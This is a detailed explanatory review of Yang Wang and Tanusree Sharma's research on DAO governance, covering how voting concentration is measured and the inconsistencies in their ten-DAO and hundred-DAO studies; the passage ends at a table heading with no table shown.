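# Yang Wang and Tanusree Sharma's research on how decentralized autonomous organizations work

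## What a DAO is and how its voting power is measured

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is an online group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens. It keeps some of its rules, and often its money, in smart contracts, which are programs that run as written when their conditions are met. These programs are stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Some DAOs run currency exchanges or lending services, while others pay for open-source software, invest jointly, or serve mainly as clubs. "Decentralized" expresses the hope that many members share power, and "autonomous" the hope that decisions take effect without a manager or an outside firm. Researchers can measure how far real DAOs meet these hopes, but the results depend a good deal on what they count.

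Yang Wang, a professor at the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, works mainly on usable privacy and security and on social computing. Tanusree Sharma completed a PhD in informatics at Illinois in 2024 and became an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University that August, according to *Tanusree Sharma CV* (2025). With various colleagues they have written two papers on how DAOs work and three on using DAO voting to decide how AI models should behave:

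- Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023), *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, on ten DAOs: preprint April 2023, conference paper May 2024.
- Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, on a hundred DAOs: preprint October 2024.
- Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, *Inclusive.AI*, the first report on their voting platform for AI questions, a project for which OpenAI gave $110,000, as the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2023) announced in August 2023.
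- *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024), on AI and political videos: preprint October 2024, conference paper 2025.
- Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, on gender stereotypes in AI images: journal article March 2026.

The first DAO, called The DAO, opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016 as a venture fund whose investors would vote on which projects to pay for. An attacker drained about $50 million in cryptocurrency from it before it began operating, and the aftermath split Ethereum into two chains. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, date the idea's revival to 2018, when the digital currency MakerDAO adopted on-chain voting, and to 2020, when the lending service Compound did the same. By 2024, more than 13,000 DAOs held $24.5 billion in their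 treasuries, according to the hundred-DAO paper.

### How a proposal becomes a decision

A member of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on Ethereum, can propose that the DAO spend some of its money. In July 2021, for example, Uniswap's voters set aside $20 million for a lobbying group. According to *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022), a proposal starts with two polls held off-chain (outside the blockchain), a "temperature check" and then a "consensus check". Each poll needs a certain number of yes-votes to pass. A proposal that passes both can go to an on-chain vote, which smart contracts record and count.

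A proposal needs 2.5 million UNI, Uniswap's governance token, to enter that final vote (the proposal threshold) and 40 million UNI to pass (the quorum). These amounts are only 0.25% and 4% of the total supply of one billion UNI, but they are far larger than most individual votes. Feichtinger and colleagues found that 88% of the votes cast in Uniswap carried fewer than 10 tokens, and 47% carried less than one.

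Each token counts as one vote. Uniswap gave its first tokens to its team, early investors and early users. Since then, anyone has been able to gain votes by buying tokens from other holders on the secondary market. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023), in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that token ownership shifted shortly before the vote on 1,202 of the 8,116 proposals they examined.

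Tokens count in a Uniswap vote only after their holder delegates them to an address, which may be the holder's own. The delegate cannot pass the voting power on to someone else. Many holders seem not to know that they must delegate first. Feichtinger and colleagues found many votes from accounts with no voting power, and suspect that the owners had never delegated to themselves.

A whale is an address that holds far more tokens than most others in the same DAO. Sharma and Wang call the addresses below the whale threshold grassroots holders. Delegation lets small holders pool their votes, but the largest blocks of delegated votes usually come from a single address. In March 2022, Uniswap's second-largest delegate, which had never voted, had almost 12.8 million UNI delegated to it, all from one address. That is five times the present proposal threshold and nearly a third of the quorum.

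DAOs differ in what happens after a successful vote. In a fully on-chain system, the proposal already contains the proposed transaction, and the contract executes it. Compound adds a timelock, a 48-hour delay between the vote and the execution. During the delay, the proposer can cancel the proposal, and so can anyone else if the proposer's balance has dropped below the proposal threshold.

On-chain voting costs money because Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction. By the end of January 2023, Uniswap's members had spent about $230,000 on proposing, delegating and voting. They had also spent nearly $3 million in extra fees on token transfers, because the code that tracks votes makes each transfer more expensive. Many DAOs avoid these fees by voting on Snapshot, a free off-chain platform. A Snapshot result doesn't move funds by itself, so someone has to carry it out, usually through a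 multisig, a wallet that executes transactions only when a set number of designated people sign.

Bankless DAO and the basketball club KrauseHouse both use a multisig wallet that needs 4 of 7 signatures. Any four signers can move the money or block a payment that the members have approved. Even if all members had equal voting power, the outcome would still depend on the seven signers. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues, in the ten-DAO paper, distinguish decentralization (how evenly voters share power and use it) from autonomy (how far a DAO carries out its decisions without human intervention or outside parties).

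### Gini, entropy and Nakamoto

For decentralization they use measures that all start from a list of voters and the number of tokens each can vote with. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income and wealth, compares every voter with every other:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of tokens voter i holds and n is the number of voters. If five voters hold 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 tokens, the differences between the ten possible pairs add up to 250, or 500 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing 500 by 2 × 5 × 100 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5. If each voter held 20 tokens, it would be 0. The Gini coefficient of wealth in most countries is between 0.7 and 0.85.

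Entropy comes from information theory and has the bit as its unit:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is voter i's share of all the tokens. The unequal group has an entropy of about 1.67 bits and the equal group about 2.32. The logarithm of a fraction is negative, hence the minus sign at the front. Sharma and colleagues leave that sign out of the formula in their 2023 paper. The entropies they report there are positive, so the slip is evidently in the printed formula and not in the calculation.

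The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together can decide the outcome. If deciding takes more than half of the tokens, the coefficient is 1 for the unequal group, because the voter with 60 tokens has a majority alone, and 3 for the equal group. Sharma and Wang's 2024 paper uses the quorum instead of a majority, counting how many voters it takes to reach the minimum voting power that a proposal needs to pass. With a quorum of 40 tokens, the equal group's coefficient is 2. Two of its five voters can pass a proposal if the others don't vote, but they lose if the other three vote no. Coefficients under the two rules are not comparable, and the gap could be large where the quorum is as low as Uniswap's 4%.

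The table adds two further cases to the worked example, all with 100 tokens in total and majority rule.

| Holdings | Gini | Entropy (bits) | Nakamoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 20 each for five voters | 0 | 2.32 | 3 |
| 60 for one voter, 1 each for forty others | 0.58 | 3.10 | 1 |
| 60 split evenly over six addresses with one owner; 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.17 | 3.22 | 5 |

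With forty small voters, the entropy is higher than with five equal ones, even though a single person still decides every vote. Entropy rises both with the number of voters and with how equal their voting power is, and doubling the number of equal voters adds exactly one bit. High entropy may therefore mostly reflect a large turnout.

The Gini coefficient has the opposite weakness in small groups, where it can understate inequality because with n voters it cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. Strike, a lending platform in the data of Feichtinger and colleagues, had only four delegates, and after the first proposals one account cast all the votes, with 131,000 tokens against a quorum of 130,000. Its Nakamoto coefficient of 1 reflects this concentration better than its Gini coefficient among delegates, which at 0.667 is the second-lowest of 21 DAOs and would suggest comparative equality.

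The last row of the table is the most troubling because no choice of measure fixes the problem. A blockchain shows addresses but not who owns them. If the holder of 60 tokens spreads them over six addresses, all the figures improve sharply, even though the same holder still controls all 60 tokens.

The measures so far don't account for whether people vote, so Sharma and Wang also apply the Gini coefficient and entropy to a voting score, which is a voter's token weight multiplied by the number of proposals they voted on. Suppose the holder of 60 tokens votes on one of ten proposals and the other four holders vote on all ten. The scores are then 60, 200, 100, 50 and 50, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.3. The lower figure fairly describes who has been using their power, but it is a poor guide to who could win the next vote, because the largest holder can still outvote the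 other four combined.

### Quadratic voting

When each token is a vote, control goes to whoever buys the most tokens. Sharma and colleagues suggested quadratic voting in 2023 for DAOs whose tokens trade on a market, and they later used it in their AI experiments. In quadratic voting, n votes for an option cost n² tokens, so the first vote costs 1 token, the second 3 more, and the tenth 19 more. A holder of 100 tokens can buy 10 votes and a holder of 4 tokens can buy 2, so an advantage of 25 to 1 in tokens shrinks to 5 to 1 in votes. Voters also get more votes in total if they spread their tokens across options. Split evenly over four options, 100 tokens buy 20 votes, compared with 10 on a single option.

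The method reduces a large holder's advantage only if each person has one account. The first vote in every account costs one token, so a holder who splits 100 tokens over 100 accounts gets 100 votes. If the holder of 4 tokens splits them too, the ratio is back at 25 to 1, as under the ordinary rule. If only the richer holder does so, the ratio is 50 to 1, which is worse.

This use of many false identities is called a Sybil attack, and it is hard for DAOs to resist because their voters are pseudonymous addresses. Even honest holders have a reason to use several addresses. As Fritsch and colleagues point out, someone who wants two delegates must first move tokens to a second address. Quadratic voting therefore needs a check on identity. In their 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues mention biometrics and physical identity documents as possible checks for future versions of their platform. Either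 would reduce the anonymity that DAOs now give members.

### What earlier studies had left open

By the time the ten-DAO preprint appeared in April 2023, others had shown that a few addresses dominate many DAOs. Fritsch and colleagues studied Compound, Uniswap and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names. They found that 8 delegates held a majority of the delegated votes in Compound on 1 March 2022, as did 11 in Uniswap and 18 in ENS. Feichtinger and colleagues extended the count to 21 DAOs with on-chain voting. Fewer than ten delegates held a majority in 17 of them, and three or fewer did in 12.

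Large delegates sometimes have enough votes to change a result, but they rarely do so in practice. Fritsch and colleagues counted how often a delegate could have changed a result by switching sides, and how often the result would have been different without that delegate's votes. One Compound delegate could have changed 5 of the 9 decisions it took part in. As a group, however, large delegates disagreed with small ones on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals. The two groups may want the same things, or small voters may follow the large delegates. Voting records are consistent with both explanations, so researchers would have to ask the voters to find out which is right.

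In the hundred-DAO paper, Sharma, Wang and colleagues write that the work by Fritsch's group had "not fully addressed the importance of participation", and they repeat the criticism in the *Inclusive.AI* report. This is a little unfair, because Fritsch's group measured turnout directly. On average, less than 10% of all tokens were used in a Compound or Uniswap vote, compared with a participation rate of about 70% among shareholders of US companies. Fritsch's group also found that delegates with more tokens tended to vote more often.

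Fritsch's group called for studies of more DAOs and more votes, and could only guess which addresses had the same owner. Both studies analysed on-chain votes weighted by tokens, so they left out DAOs that vote on Snapshot and those that give each person one vote. Neither study included interviews with members or followed an off-chain decision to the point where a handful of signers must act on it.

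## The study of ten DAOs, 2022 to 2024

Sharma and colleagues analysed the votes, proposals and smart contracts of ten DAOs and interviewed people who run such groups. They chose DAOs founded between 2019 and 2022 for their popularity, market value and variety of purposes and governance software. Five vote off-chain and five on-chain. BitDAO, an investment group, had the largest treasury, at $1.6 billion, while some others held almost nothing. The team collected the smart contracts in November 2022 and searched forum discussions by hand to find out what had happened to off-chain proposals. Because the sample was hand-picked, the study can show how differently DAOs work but not how common each arrangement is.

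### What the experts said

Sharma and colleagues count ten one-to-one interviews in their introduction. Their methods section and appendix list eight, with seven men and one woman, plus a group session with ten experts and a breakout session with more than ten. The numbering may explain some of the discrepancy, since they quote a "P9" from the funding organization Gitcoin, which the appendix lists under the group session.

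Most of the participants were founders or leaders of DAOs, so the researchers heard little from ordinary token holders. The researchers also presented their own initial ideas for measures before asking for others, so the experts' support for those measures is weaker evidence than if the experts had suggested them unprompted.

One expert doubted that a DAO could call itself decentralized if three or four whales among its 10,000 holders had 51% of the power. Another, who had worked at MakerDAO, said that proposals often miss the quorum without whale votes, so proposers lobby whales. Some experts defended a degree of central control, at least in a DAO's early days.

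An interviewee from the analytics company DAOHQ said that many holders vote alike because they don't read proposals and copy the whales who voted earlier, trusting them to know what they are doing. The same person had avoided voting against a proposal for fear of losing reputation, and said that people dislike taking part in governance and end up speculating on the token price. Another interviewee said that many whales began as members of the managing team and still talk in private channels. If so, they may vote alike because they have already agreed.

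*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites these interviews as evidence of herding, in which voters align with influential members to protect their reputation. The interviews show that this happens, but the printed quotations about copying whales and peer pressure all come from one person, so they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

The experts disagreed most about autonomy. Many took it to mean "less human intervention, more tool use", while a few understood it as freedom from outside control, for example by the US government. Sharma and colleagues kept both meanings.

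### Who holds the votes

The table gives the results for voting power. The last column shows the correlation between a voter's token weight and the number of proposals they took part in. A positive value means larger holders vote more often.

| DAO | Voters | Gini | Nakamoto | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound (lending) | 2,483 | 0.98 | 15 | 0.27 |
| BitDAO (investment) | 284 | 0.96 | 6 | 0.21 |
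| AssangeDAO (social cause) | 1,066 | 0.84 | 50 | 0.24 |
| Proof of Humanity (identity registry) | 3,086 | 0.05 | 1,448 | 0.38 |
| Bankless DAO (crypto projects) | 3,234 | 0.70 | 268 | 0.05 |
| KrauseHouse (basketball) | 592 | 0.91 | 7 | 0.05 |
| Livepeer (video) | 368 | 0.91 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Meta Gamma Delta (social) | 19 | 0.03 | 9 | −0.89 |
| MolochDAO (public goods) | 15 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.18 |
| dxDAO (trading software) | 278 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.03 |

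In Compound, 15 of the 2,483 voting addresses (0.6%) could decide a vote, compared with 1,448 (47%) in Proof of Humanity. Proof of Humanity keeps a registry of verified people on Ethereum and gives each of them one vote. Members can delegate their votes, but delegates gain only the square root of the number of votes delegated to them. If 16 people delegate to one member, that member has 1 + √16 = 5 votes, whereas the 17 people would have 17 votes if they voted separately.

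Sharma and colleagues conclude that almost all the DAOs are poorly decentralized. This is convincing for Compound, BitDAO, KrauseHouse and Livepeer. They also include Meta Gamma Delta, although its members have nearly equal power. Its entropy is 4.22 bits, and the maximum for 19 voters is 4.25. Its problem is that it has too few voters, which calls for a different remedy than unequal power does.

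Even the number of voters is uncertain. An overview in the paper lists 4,100 active members for Compound and 60 for MolochDAO, but the results list 2,483 and 15.

Five DAOs have a clear positive correlation between token weight and participation, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that concentration is worse because rich holders are more active. The relationship is mostly weak. In Compound, the correlation is 0.27, so token weight accounts for about 7% of the variation in how often voters take part. In Proof of Humanity, where members differ in weight only through delegation, the correlation of 0.38 may simply mean that people delegate to members who take part. Meta Gamma Delta's correlation of −0.89 comes from 19 people whose weights hardly differ.

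The researchers also drew a network for each DAO, linking two addresses if they had voted the same way on the same proposal. They then sorted the addresses into clusters using an algorithm that takes random walks along the links. Compound had ten clusters and 32 whales. Compound publishes profiles of its larger voters, so the team could identify many of the whales. Those from industry and educational institutions tended to vote like the "key opinion leaders", individuals with large holdings and a following in the community, while non-profits tended to side with grassroots holders. Sharma and colleagues found votes polarized by token holdings in Compound, AssangeDAO, Bankless DAO and KrauseHouse, and a more even pattern in Proof of Humanity, Meta Gamma Delta and MolochDAO.

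These networks are hard to interpret, as Fábrega and colleagues also object. Two people who would agree on everything have no link if they never voted on the same proposal, so a cluster may consist of people who were active in the same months. Two people also have a link if they agreed once and disagreed ten times. Sharma and colleagues take dxDAO's clustering coefficient of 0.99 to mean that voting behaviour was 99% similar, but one popular vote could have produced a coefficient that high. The 270 addresses in dxDAO have 35,520 links among them, and a single proposal on which 267 addresses voted the same way would produce 35,511 of these.

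### Whose proposals pass

Between May 2020 and December 2022, Compound's members voted on 128 proposals. Key opinion leaders and organizations, such as the trading firm Alameda Research, submitted 101 of them. Proposals from these two groups succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for those from grassroots authors.

The gap is large, but the paper doesn't give the number of grassroots proposals. It can't be all of the remaining 27, because half of 27 is not a whole number. The gap also doesn't show that having more tokens makes a proposal succeed. A proposer in Compound needs 25,000 tokens, held or delegated, and the quorum is 400,000, so someone who just qualifies has about 6% of the votes required. Organizations may also have staff who can write better proposals and sound out other voters beforehand.

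Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of tokens with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change with the proposer's holdings. For Compound they report a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.00676. The other figures they print don't fit this account:

- The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.244048 down to 1.000015, so its lower bound is above its upper bound.
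- A second test, which allows for some authors submitting several proposals, is supposed to confirm the result. Its printed p-value is "greater than 0.05", which by the usual convention means that it doesn't.

One extra token can hardly raise the odds by 24%, so 1.000015 may be the odds ratio itself and not a bound. If so, an additional 25,000 tokens would multiply the odds by about 1.5, which is believable, but readers have to guess at this interpretation. The success rates are better evidence because they don't depend on the regression.

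The regressions also showed an effect in KrauseHouse and dxDAO but none in BitDAO, Bankless DAO or AssangeDAO. The authors explain the missing effect by the rules of those three DAOs, which let only approved or qualifying addresses make proposals. Another, simpler reason is that so few proposals failed that the regressions had almost no variation in outcomes to explain. Voters passed 10 of 11 proposals in AssangeDAO, 16 of 18 in BitDAO and 48 of 51 in Bankless DAO.

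Control over who can submit proposals could matter more than these tests can detect. Only five addresses submitted KrauseHouse's 131 proposals, and two submitted all of AssangeDAO's. Members of such DAOs can reject proposals, but most can't put one to a vote themselves.

### Whether equal votes lead to decentralization

The study's most hopeful result is that DAOs with one vote per person became more decentralized over time, while those that weight votes by tokens became less decentralized. Sharma and colleagues repeat this in the abstract of the 2024 conference version. The result is based on two DAOs, Proof of Humanity and Meta Gamma Delta, and one measure, entropy.

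The team fitted a straight line to each measure over time. Entropy rose by 0.0226 bits per step in Proof of Humanity and by 0.0194 in Meta Gamma Delta. Entropy among voters with equal power depends only on their number, so these slopes would correspond to about 1.6% and 1.4% more voters per step. Attracting voters is good for a DAO, but it doesn't make power more equal among them. Meta Gamma Delta's Gini coefficient stayed flat, and Proof of Humanity's rose slightly, by 0.0016 per step (p = 0.020). The team treated a rise half as large in Compound as evidence that decentralization was getting worse.

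Sharma and colleagues have a reason for preferring entropy here. In Proof of Humanity, unequal turnout is a bigger problem than unequal token weights. The Gini coefficient is 0.05 for token weights but 0.73 for voting scores, which take turnout into account. But then the natural test would be whether the Gini coefficient for voting scores fell over time, and a growing number of voters doesn't show whether it did.

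The evidence for a decline among DAOs with token-weighted votes is somewhat stronger. Compound, BitDAO, AssangeDAO, Bankless DAO and KrauseHouse got significantly worse on at least one of the two measures, though only Compound and Bankless DAO did so on both. Livepeer, MolochDAO and dxDAO had no significant trend. These results don't separate the effect of the voting rule from the effects of other differences, such as age, size or the amount of money at stake.

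Proof of Humanity, which scored best in the study, was in a governance crisis during the period the data covers. It had attracted more than 17,000 registrants within two years, and in November 2022 its members decided to split the project in two. In the ethnographic study *Proof of Humanity*, Cossar, Merk and colleagues (2024) conclude that weak democratic procedures had deepened the community's divisions. According to MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026), a case study of the failure, members argued in rival Telegram groups and disputed who should run them. The two founding organizations also disagreed over the project's direction. The Gini coefficient of 0.05 accurately measured how evenly members shared votes, but members had no shared place to settle what to vote on.

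### The puzzle of dxDAO

Sharma and colleagues suggest that DAOs could separate voting power from money by using votes that nobody can sell. dxDAO already did this, as they note in their hundred-DAO paper, but it has the worst figures in the table, and one address appears able to decide everything.

This can hardly be right. The reported entropy of 6.21 × 10⁻¹² bits would mean that the other 277 voters together held less than a trillionth of the voting power, yet dxDAO had 33 whales according to the same paper. In August 2020, according to DXdao's *Manifesto*, the DAO had about 1.3 million units of voting power, called reputation, which it had first distributed to 399 addresses. A trillionth of that total is about a millionth of one unit.

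*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó, 2025) independently measured dxDAO and reported very different results. It covered all the DAOs on the platform dxDAO used, over the platform's whole life. dxDAO had 489 members on Ethereum, a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and a Nakamoto coefficient of 16. Only about 132 members (27%) had voted, fewer than half of the 278 voters in the ten-DAO study. The two studies cover different periods, and Davó counted all members while the ten-DAO study counted only voters. But those differences can't explain why the Nakamoto coefficient was 16 in Davó's study and 1 in the ten-DAO study, where a single address supposedly held everything.

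The most likely explanation is an error in the data. Ethereum contracts usually store amounts as whole numbers in units of 10⁻¹⁸ of a token. If the researchers' data had one voter's balance in these units and the rest in tokens, that voter would appear to own almost all the tokens. If the balances are wrong, the finding that token holdings predict successful proposals in dxDAO is also in doubt, because it depends on the same kind of data.

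dxDAO remains a counterexample, though a milder one. With 16 members able to form a majority, it was about as concentrated as Compound, whose tokens anyone can buy. The first distribution helps to explain why. dxDAO gave out 380,000 units to people who locked up cryptocurrency for two weeks, 500,000 to people who traded on an exchange or registered another token, and 100,000 to people who bought them. All these routes favoured people with money to commit, even though nobody could sell the votes afterwards.

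Later, voting power went to people who worked for the DAO. Under the rules in DXdao's *Reputation Based Governance*, full-time contributors could request 0.1667% of the voting power for each month of work, up to 4%. Someone who earns 4% this way arguably deserves it, but a small group of such people can still come to dominate the voting.

In practice, a proposal in dxDAO could pass with far less than a majority of all votes. Anyone could bet tokens on a proposal's success, and a proposal with enough bets in its favour needed only more yes-votes than no-votes. Davó found that on average 0.8% of members voted on a proposal, or about five people, counting members on both of dxDAO's blockchains. The Nakamoto coefficient doesn't capture this, because it is based on the assumption that someone must control half of all votes.

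### From a vote to an action

Sharma and colleagues assessed autonomy by examining how each DAO turns a successful vote into a transaction. Compound, Meta Gamma Delta, MolochDAO and dxDAO do this entirely on-chain, and nobody can alter the transaction once the proposer has submitted it.

Five others depend on a multisig wallet. Livepeer votes on-chain but needs two of three signers to act. AssangeDAO needs three of seven signers, while Bankless DAO and KrauseHouse each need four. BitDAO needs three of six, so three people could move money from its $1.6 billion treasury, fewer than its already low Nakamoto coefficient of 6 suggests.

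Proof of Humanity uses a third arrangement, the Kleros Governor. According to Proof of Humanity's *Join the DAOs*, someone submits a deposit and the code that would carry out a decision. If nobody objects, the contract runs the code. If the code differs from what members agreed, anyone can challenge it and win the deposit. Kleros, an online arbitration service, settles the dispute. No fixed group of signers has control, but people still have to write and check the code.

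The researchers then read the proposals of nine DAOs to find what share depended on outside parties after the vote, such as someone paid to do future work. They left out dxDAO because it had too many proposals to read. The share was 74.81% in KrauseHouse, zero in Meta Gamma Delta and below 30% in all the others. In the preprint's abstract, Sharma and colleagues say that Compound and KrauseHouse relied more on third parties than others, but Compound's share was 16.06%, the median of the nine. They dropped the comparison from the conference abstract.

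The measure also may not capture autonomy. KrauseHouse scores badly because it mostly pays people for promised hours of work, while Meta Gamma Delta scores perfectly because its proposals ask for membership or money and promise nothing. By this standard, a DAO is more autonomous if it gives money away than if it hires someone. The more useful finding is how DAOs limit the risk of hiring. Some pay in a continuous stream or after each completed task, and others have a committee hold the funds in a multisig.

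Finally, the team checked whether the DAOs carried out the proposals that had passed. Of the four fully on-chain DAOs, Compound left 6 of 110 unexecuted, mostly because corrected proposals had replaced them, and the other three left none. AssangeDAO, BitDAO and Bankless DAO had no known failures, although the team couldn't trace four of their 74 passed proposals.

KrauseHouse did much worse. Of its 113 passed proposals, 14 went unexecuted and the researchers could not establish what had happened to another 44, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 12% to 51%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that DAOs tend to honour their votes even where no program forces them to. That holds for most of the sample, but nobody can tell from the available records whether it holds for KrauseHouse, and its members would have had the same difficulty.

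Proof of Humanity left 9 of 87 passed proposals unexecuted, and the status of another 5 is unknown. When Kleros launched the DAO, it promised in *Democracy Awakens* that the Governor would automatically turn all accepted proposals into code. The decision to split the project was much harder to execute than a routine software update. Under Proof of Humanity's *HIP-74*, each side had to get a constitution approved, and the two sides would then divide the funds equally. In July 2023, eight months after the decision, a member proposed repealing it. drlorente97.eth (2023) pointed out in *HIP-84* that nobody had yet carried out the split.

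## The study of a hundred DAOs, 2024, and later evidence

For their larger study, Sharma and colleagues replaced the hand-picked sample with a random one. They took 2,391 DAOs from the analytics site DeepDAO and sorted them by four factors: type (ten kinds, such as financial services, investment or research), treasury size (four bands), voting system (Snapshot, on-chain or other), and whether the governance token has a market value. From these groups they drew 100 DAOs, founded between 2019 and 2023, in proportion to each group's size. They used programs to collect the voting records, mostly from Snapshot.

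A stratified sample should resemble the whole population better than the first ten DAOs did. But the four factors allow 240 combinations, so 100 DAOs can't cover them all. Sharma and colleagues also write that they prioritized popularity and market capitalization, which is hard to reconcile with a random draw. The table of results lists only 91 of the 100 DAOs.

The Gini coefficient of voting power averages 0.79 in those 91 DAOs, and 0.86 when turnout is included. The average Nakamoto coefficient is 36, but CityDAO, a social DAO with a coefficient of 1,046, raises it considerably. The median is 9, so in half of the DAOs nine or fewer addresses could meet the quorum by themselves.

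The researchers set out six hypotheses:

- A governance token with a higher secondary market value goes with less decentralization.
- Decentralization differs by type of DAO.
- A high market capitalization goes with less decentralization.
- A large treasury goes with less decentralization.
- When grassroots participation rises over time, so does decentralization.
- Lower variance in voting power goes with more decentralization.

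They report no results for market capitalization or treasury size. In the abstract they present the last two hypotheses as findings, but both have little support. The paper doesn't track the turnout of small holders over time, which would be needed to test the participation hypothesis. The variance hypothesis is close to true by definition, because the Gini coefficient measures how unequal voting power is.

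### Tokens that trade on a market

The main result, which concerns the first hypothesis, is that DAOs with tradable tokens had higher Gini coefficients, both on average over time (t ≈ 5.05) and at the latest date (t ≈ 3.47). Of the 100 DAOs, 67 had tokens with a secondary market value, 15 did not, and the rest were unspecified. A t value is the gap between two averages divided by its standard error, and values this large rarely arise by chance. With these group sizes, a t of 5.05 corresponds to a large gap of about 1.4 standard deviations.

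Entropy, however, was similar in the two groups. Results for the Nakamoto coefficient were inconsistent, and in the earlier part of the data the DAOs *without* a market had the lower values, meaning that fewer voters were enough to decide a vote.

One possible reason is that a market attracts many tiny holders. Suppose ten members hold 10 tokens each, and 990 newcomers then acquire a hundredth of a token each. The Gini coefficient jumps from 0 to 0.90. Entropy rises from 3.32 to 4.36 bits, which counts as an improvement, and a majority still takes six of the original members. If something like this happened in the sample, tradable tokens brought in many holders with almost no power, and the largest holders' control may have hardly changed. Sharma and colleagues recommend that DAOs monitor the Gini coefficient because its results were the most consistent, but it is also the measure that many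 tiny holders distort most.

They also ran regressions that control for the type of DAO, and here the printed figures contradict the text:

| Outcome or predictor | Coefficient | Printed p-value | Authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary market, average Gini | 0.3019 | 0.807 | significant |
| Secondary market, current Gini | 0.0584 | < 0.001 | not significant |
| Social DAO, Gini | 1.1545 | 0.028 | less unequal |
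| DeFi DAO, Gini | 0.1121 | 0.003 | more unequal |
| Investment DAO, Gini | 0.1273 | 0.070 | more unequal |

The first two p-values were probably swapped, since switching them makes both interpretations correct. If so, the regression supports a large gap in the average over time but none in the current figures after controlling for the type of DAO. This result is weaker than the t-tests suggest, and the paper's conclusions don't reflect it.

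The coefficient for social DAOs can't be right either. It is positive, which would mean these DAOs are more unequal, and it exceeds 1, although the Gini coefficient only runs from 0 to 1. It may be a misprint for −0.1545, which would fit both the text and the size of the other coefficients.

Even a clean regression could not show that trading concentrates votes, because DAOs whose tokens have no market value are largely social and research groups, which differ from the others in purpose and in the money at stake. Votes may also be concentrated before anyone sells a token. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues explain in their review of the field in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) that DAOs typically reserve some tokens for contributors and investors at the start, and often distribute the users' share in proportion to what each has invested. Nobody could sell votes in dxDAO, yet they ended up about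 as concentrated as Compound's.

Trading can concentrate votes in particular cases. In mid-2024, according to the same review, a large holder known as Humpy accumulated Compound tokens from several wallets and used them to pass a proposal that sent part of Compound's reserves to a vault under Humpy's control. Humpy could not have gained votes this way if they could not be sold. This case does not show how much of the general gap comes from such purchases. Comparing the same DAOs before and after their tokens began to trade would be a better way to find out.

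### Types, turnout and trends

Research, data-analysis, social and sports DAOs had lower Gini coefficients than infrastructure, funding, product and investment DAOs. The evidence for this difference is borderline. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups share the same average, gave a p-value of 0.05, and some DAOs also belong to more than one type.

Sharma and colleagues also repeated their earlier test of whether larger holders vote more often. They name 15 DAOs with a "significant positive correlation", but in their table 11 of these have p-values above 0.05, including 1inch, Arbitrum, Gnosis and SushiSwap. The other four have correlations of 0.056 or less, so voting power accounts for at most 0.3% of the variation in turnout. Other DAOs in the table are better evidence for their claim. About 40 of the 91 DAOs have a significant positive correlation, and in a few, such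 as Cabin (0.63) and Polywrap (0.85), it is strong. Larger holders do vote more often in many DAOs, though usually only a little more.

Most DAOs in finance, investment and infrastructure became less decentralized over time, according to Sharma and colleagues. The Gini coefficient rose significantly in SushiSwap, Lido, Ribbon and OlympusDAO. CityDAO, LexDAO and Friends with Benefits became more decentralized. Some DAOs didn't fit the pattern. Curve and TrueFi, both financial, became slightly more decentralized, while Gitcoin and Cabin became less so. The paper cites a table for the regression results behind these trends, but the table doesn't contain them, so the size of the changes is hard to judge.

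CityDAO uses quadratic voting, and the researchers say this "may have contributed" to its improvement. They did not compare CityDAO before and after it adopted the method, or with similar DAOs that lack it. They also measured the improvement by entropy, so a larger turnout alone could explain it. CityDAO's Gini coefficient is 0.25 for voting power and 0.61 once turnout is counted, so its members differ much more in how often they vote than in how much power they have.

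### What a list of addresses leaves out

Like the ten-DAO figures, these figures can't show whether several addresses have the same owner or always vote together. The study also covers only people who voted, so it leaves out large holders who have stayed silent but could overturn the next decision. In their discussion, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the problems of large holders who don't vote and of aligned voters. Exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase are an extreme case of silent holders. Balietti and colleagues note that these exchanges hold large amounts of governance tokens and could vote with them, but never have.

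When turnout is low, a modest share of tokens can decide a vote. Fábrega and colleagues give the example of a vote in which half of all tokens go unused and the voters other than whales favour a proposal by two to one. Whales with 12.6% of all tokens can then defeat it.

In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) proposed voting-bloc entropy, a measure that addresses some of these gaps. It counts voters with closely aligned interests as one bloc and measures how evenly the blocs share the tokens. Token holders who take no interest in the votes also form a bloc, the "inactivity whale". Delegation can make a DAO more decentralized by this measure because it moves tokens from one huge passive bloc to several active delegates.

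Nobody can observe interests directly, so in their 2025 paper Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records. They take ten proposals at a time, use a clustering algorithm to sort the voters into three groups with similar records, and add up the tokens in each group. Their main measure is the min-entropy, −log₂ of the largest group's share of the tokens. In the earlier example of an owner who splits 60 of 100 tokens among six addresses, the min-entropy stays at 0.74 bits as long as the addresses vote alike.

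The table gives their averages for four DAOs. The last column converts the min-entropy back into an approximate share for the largest bloc.

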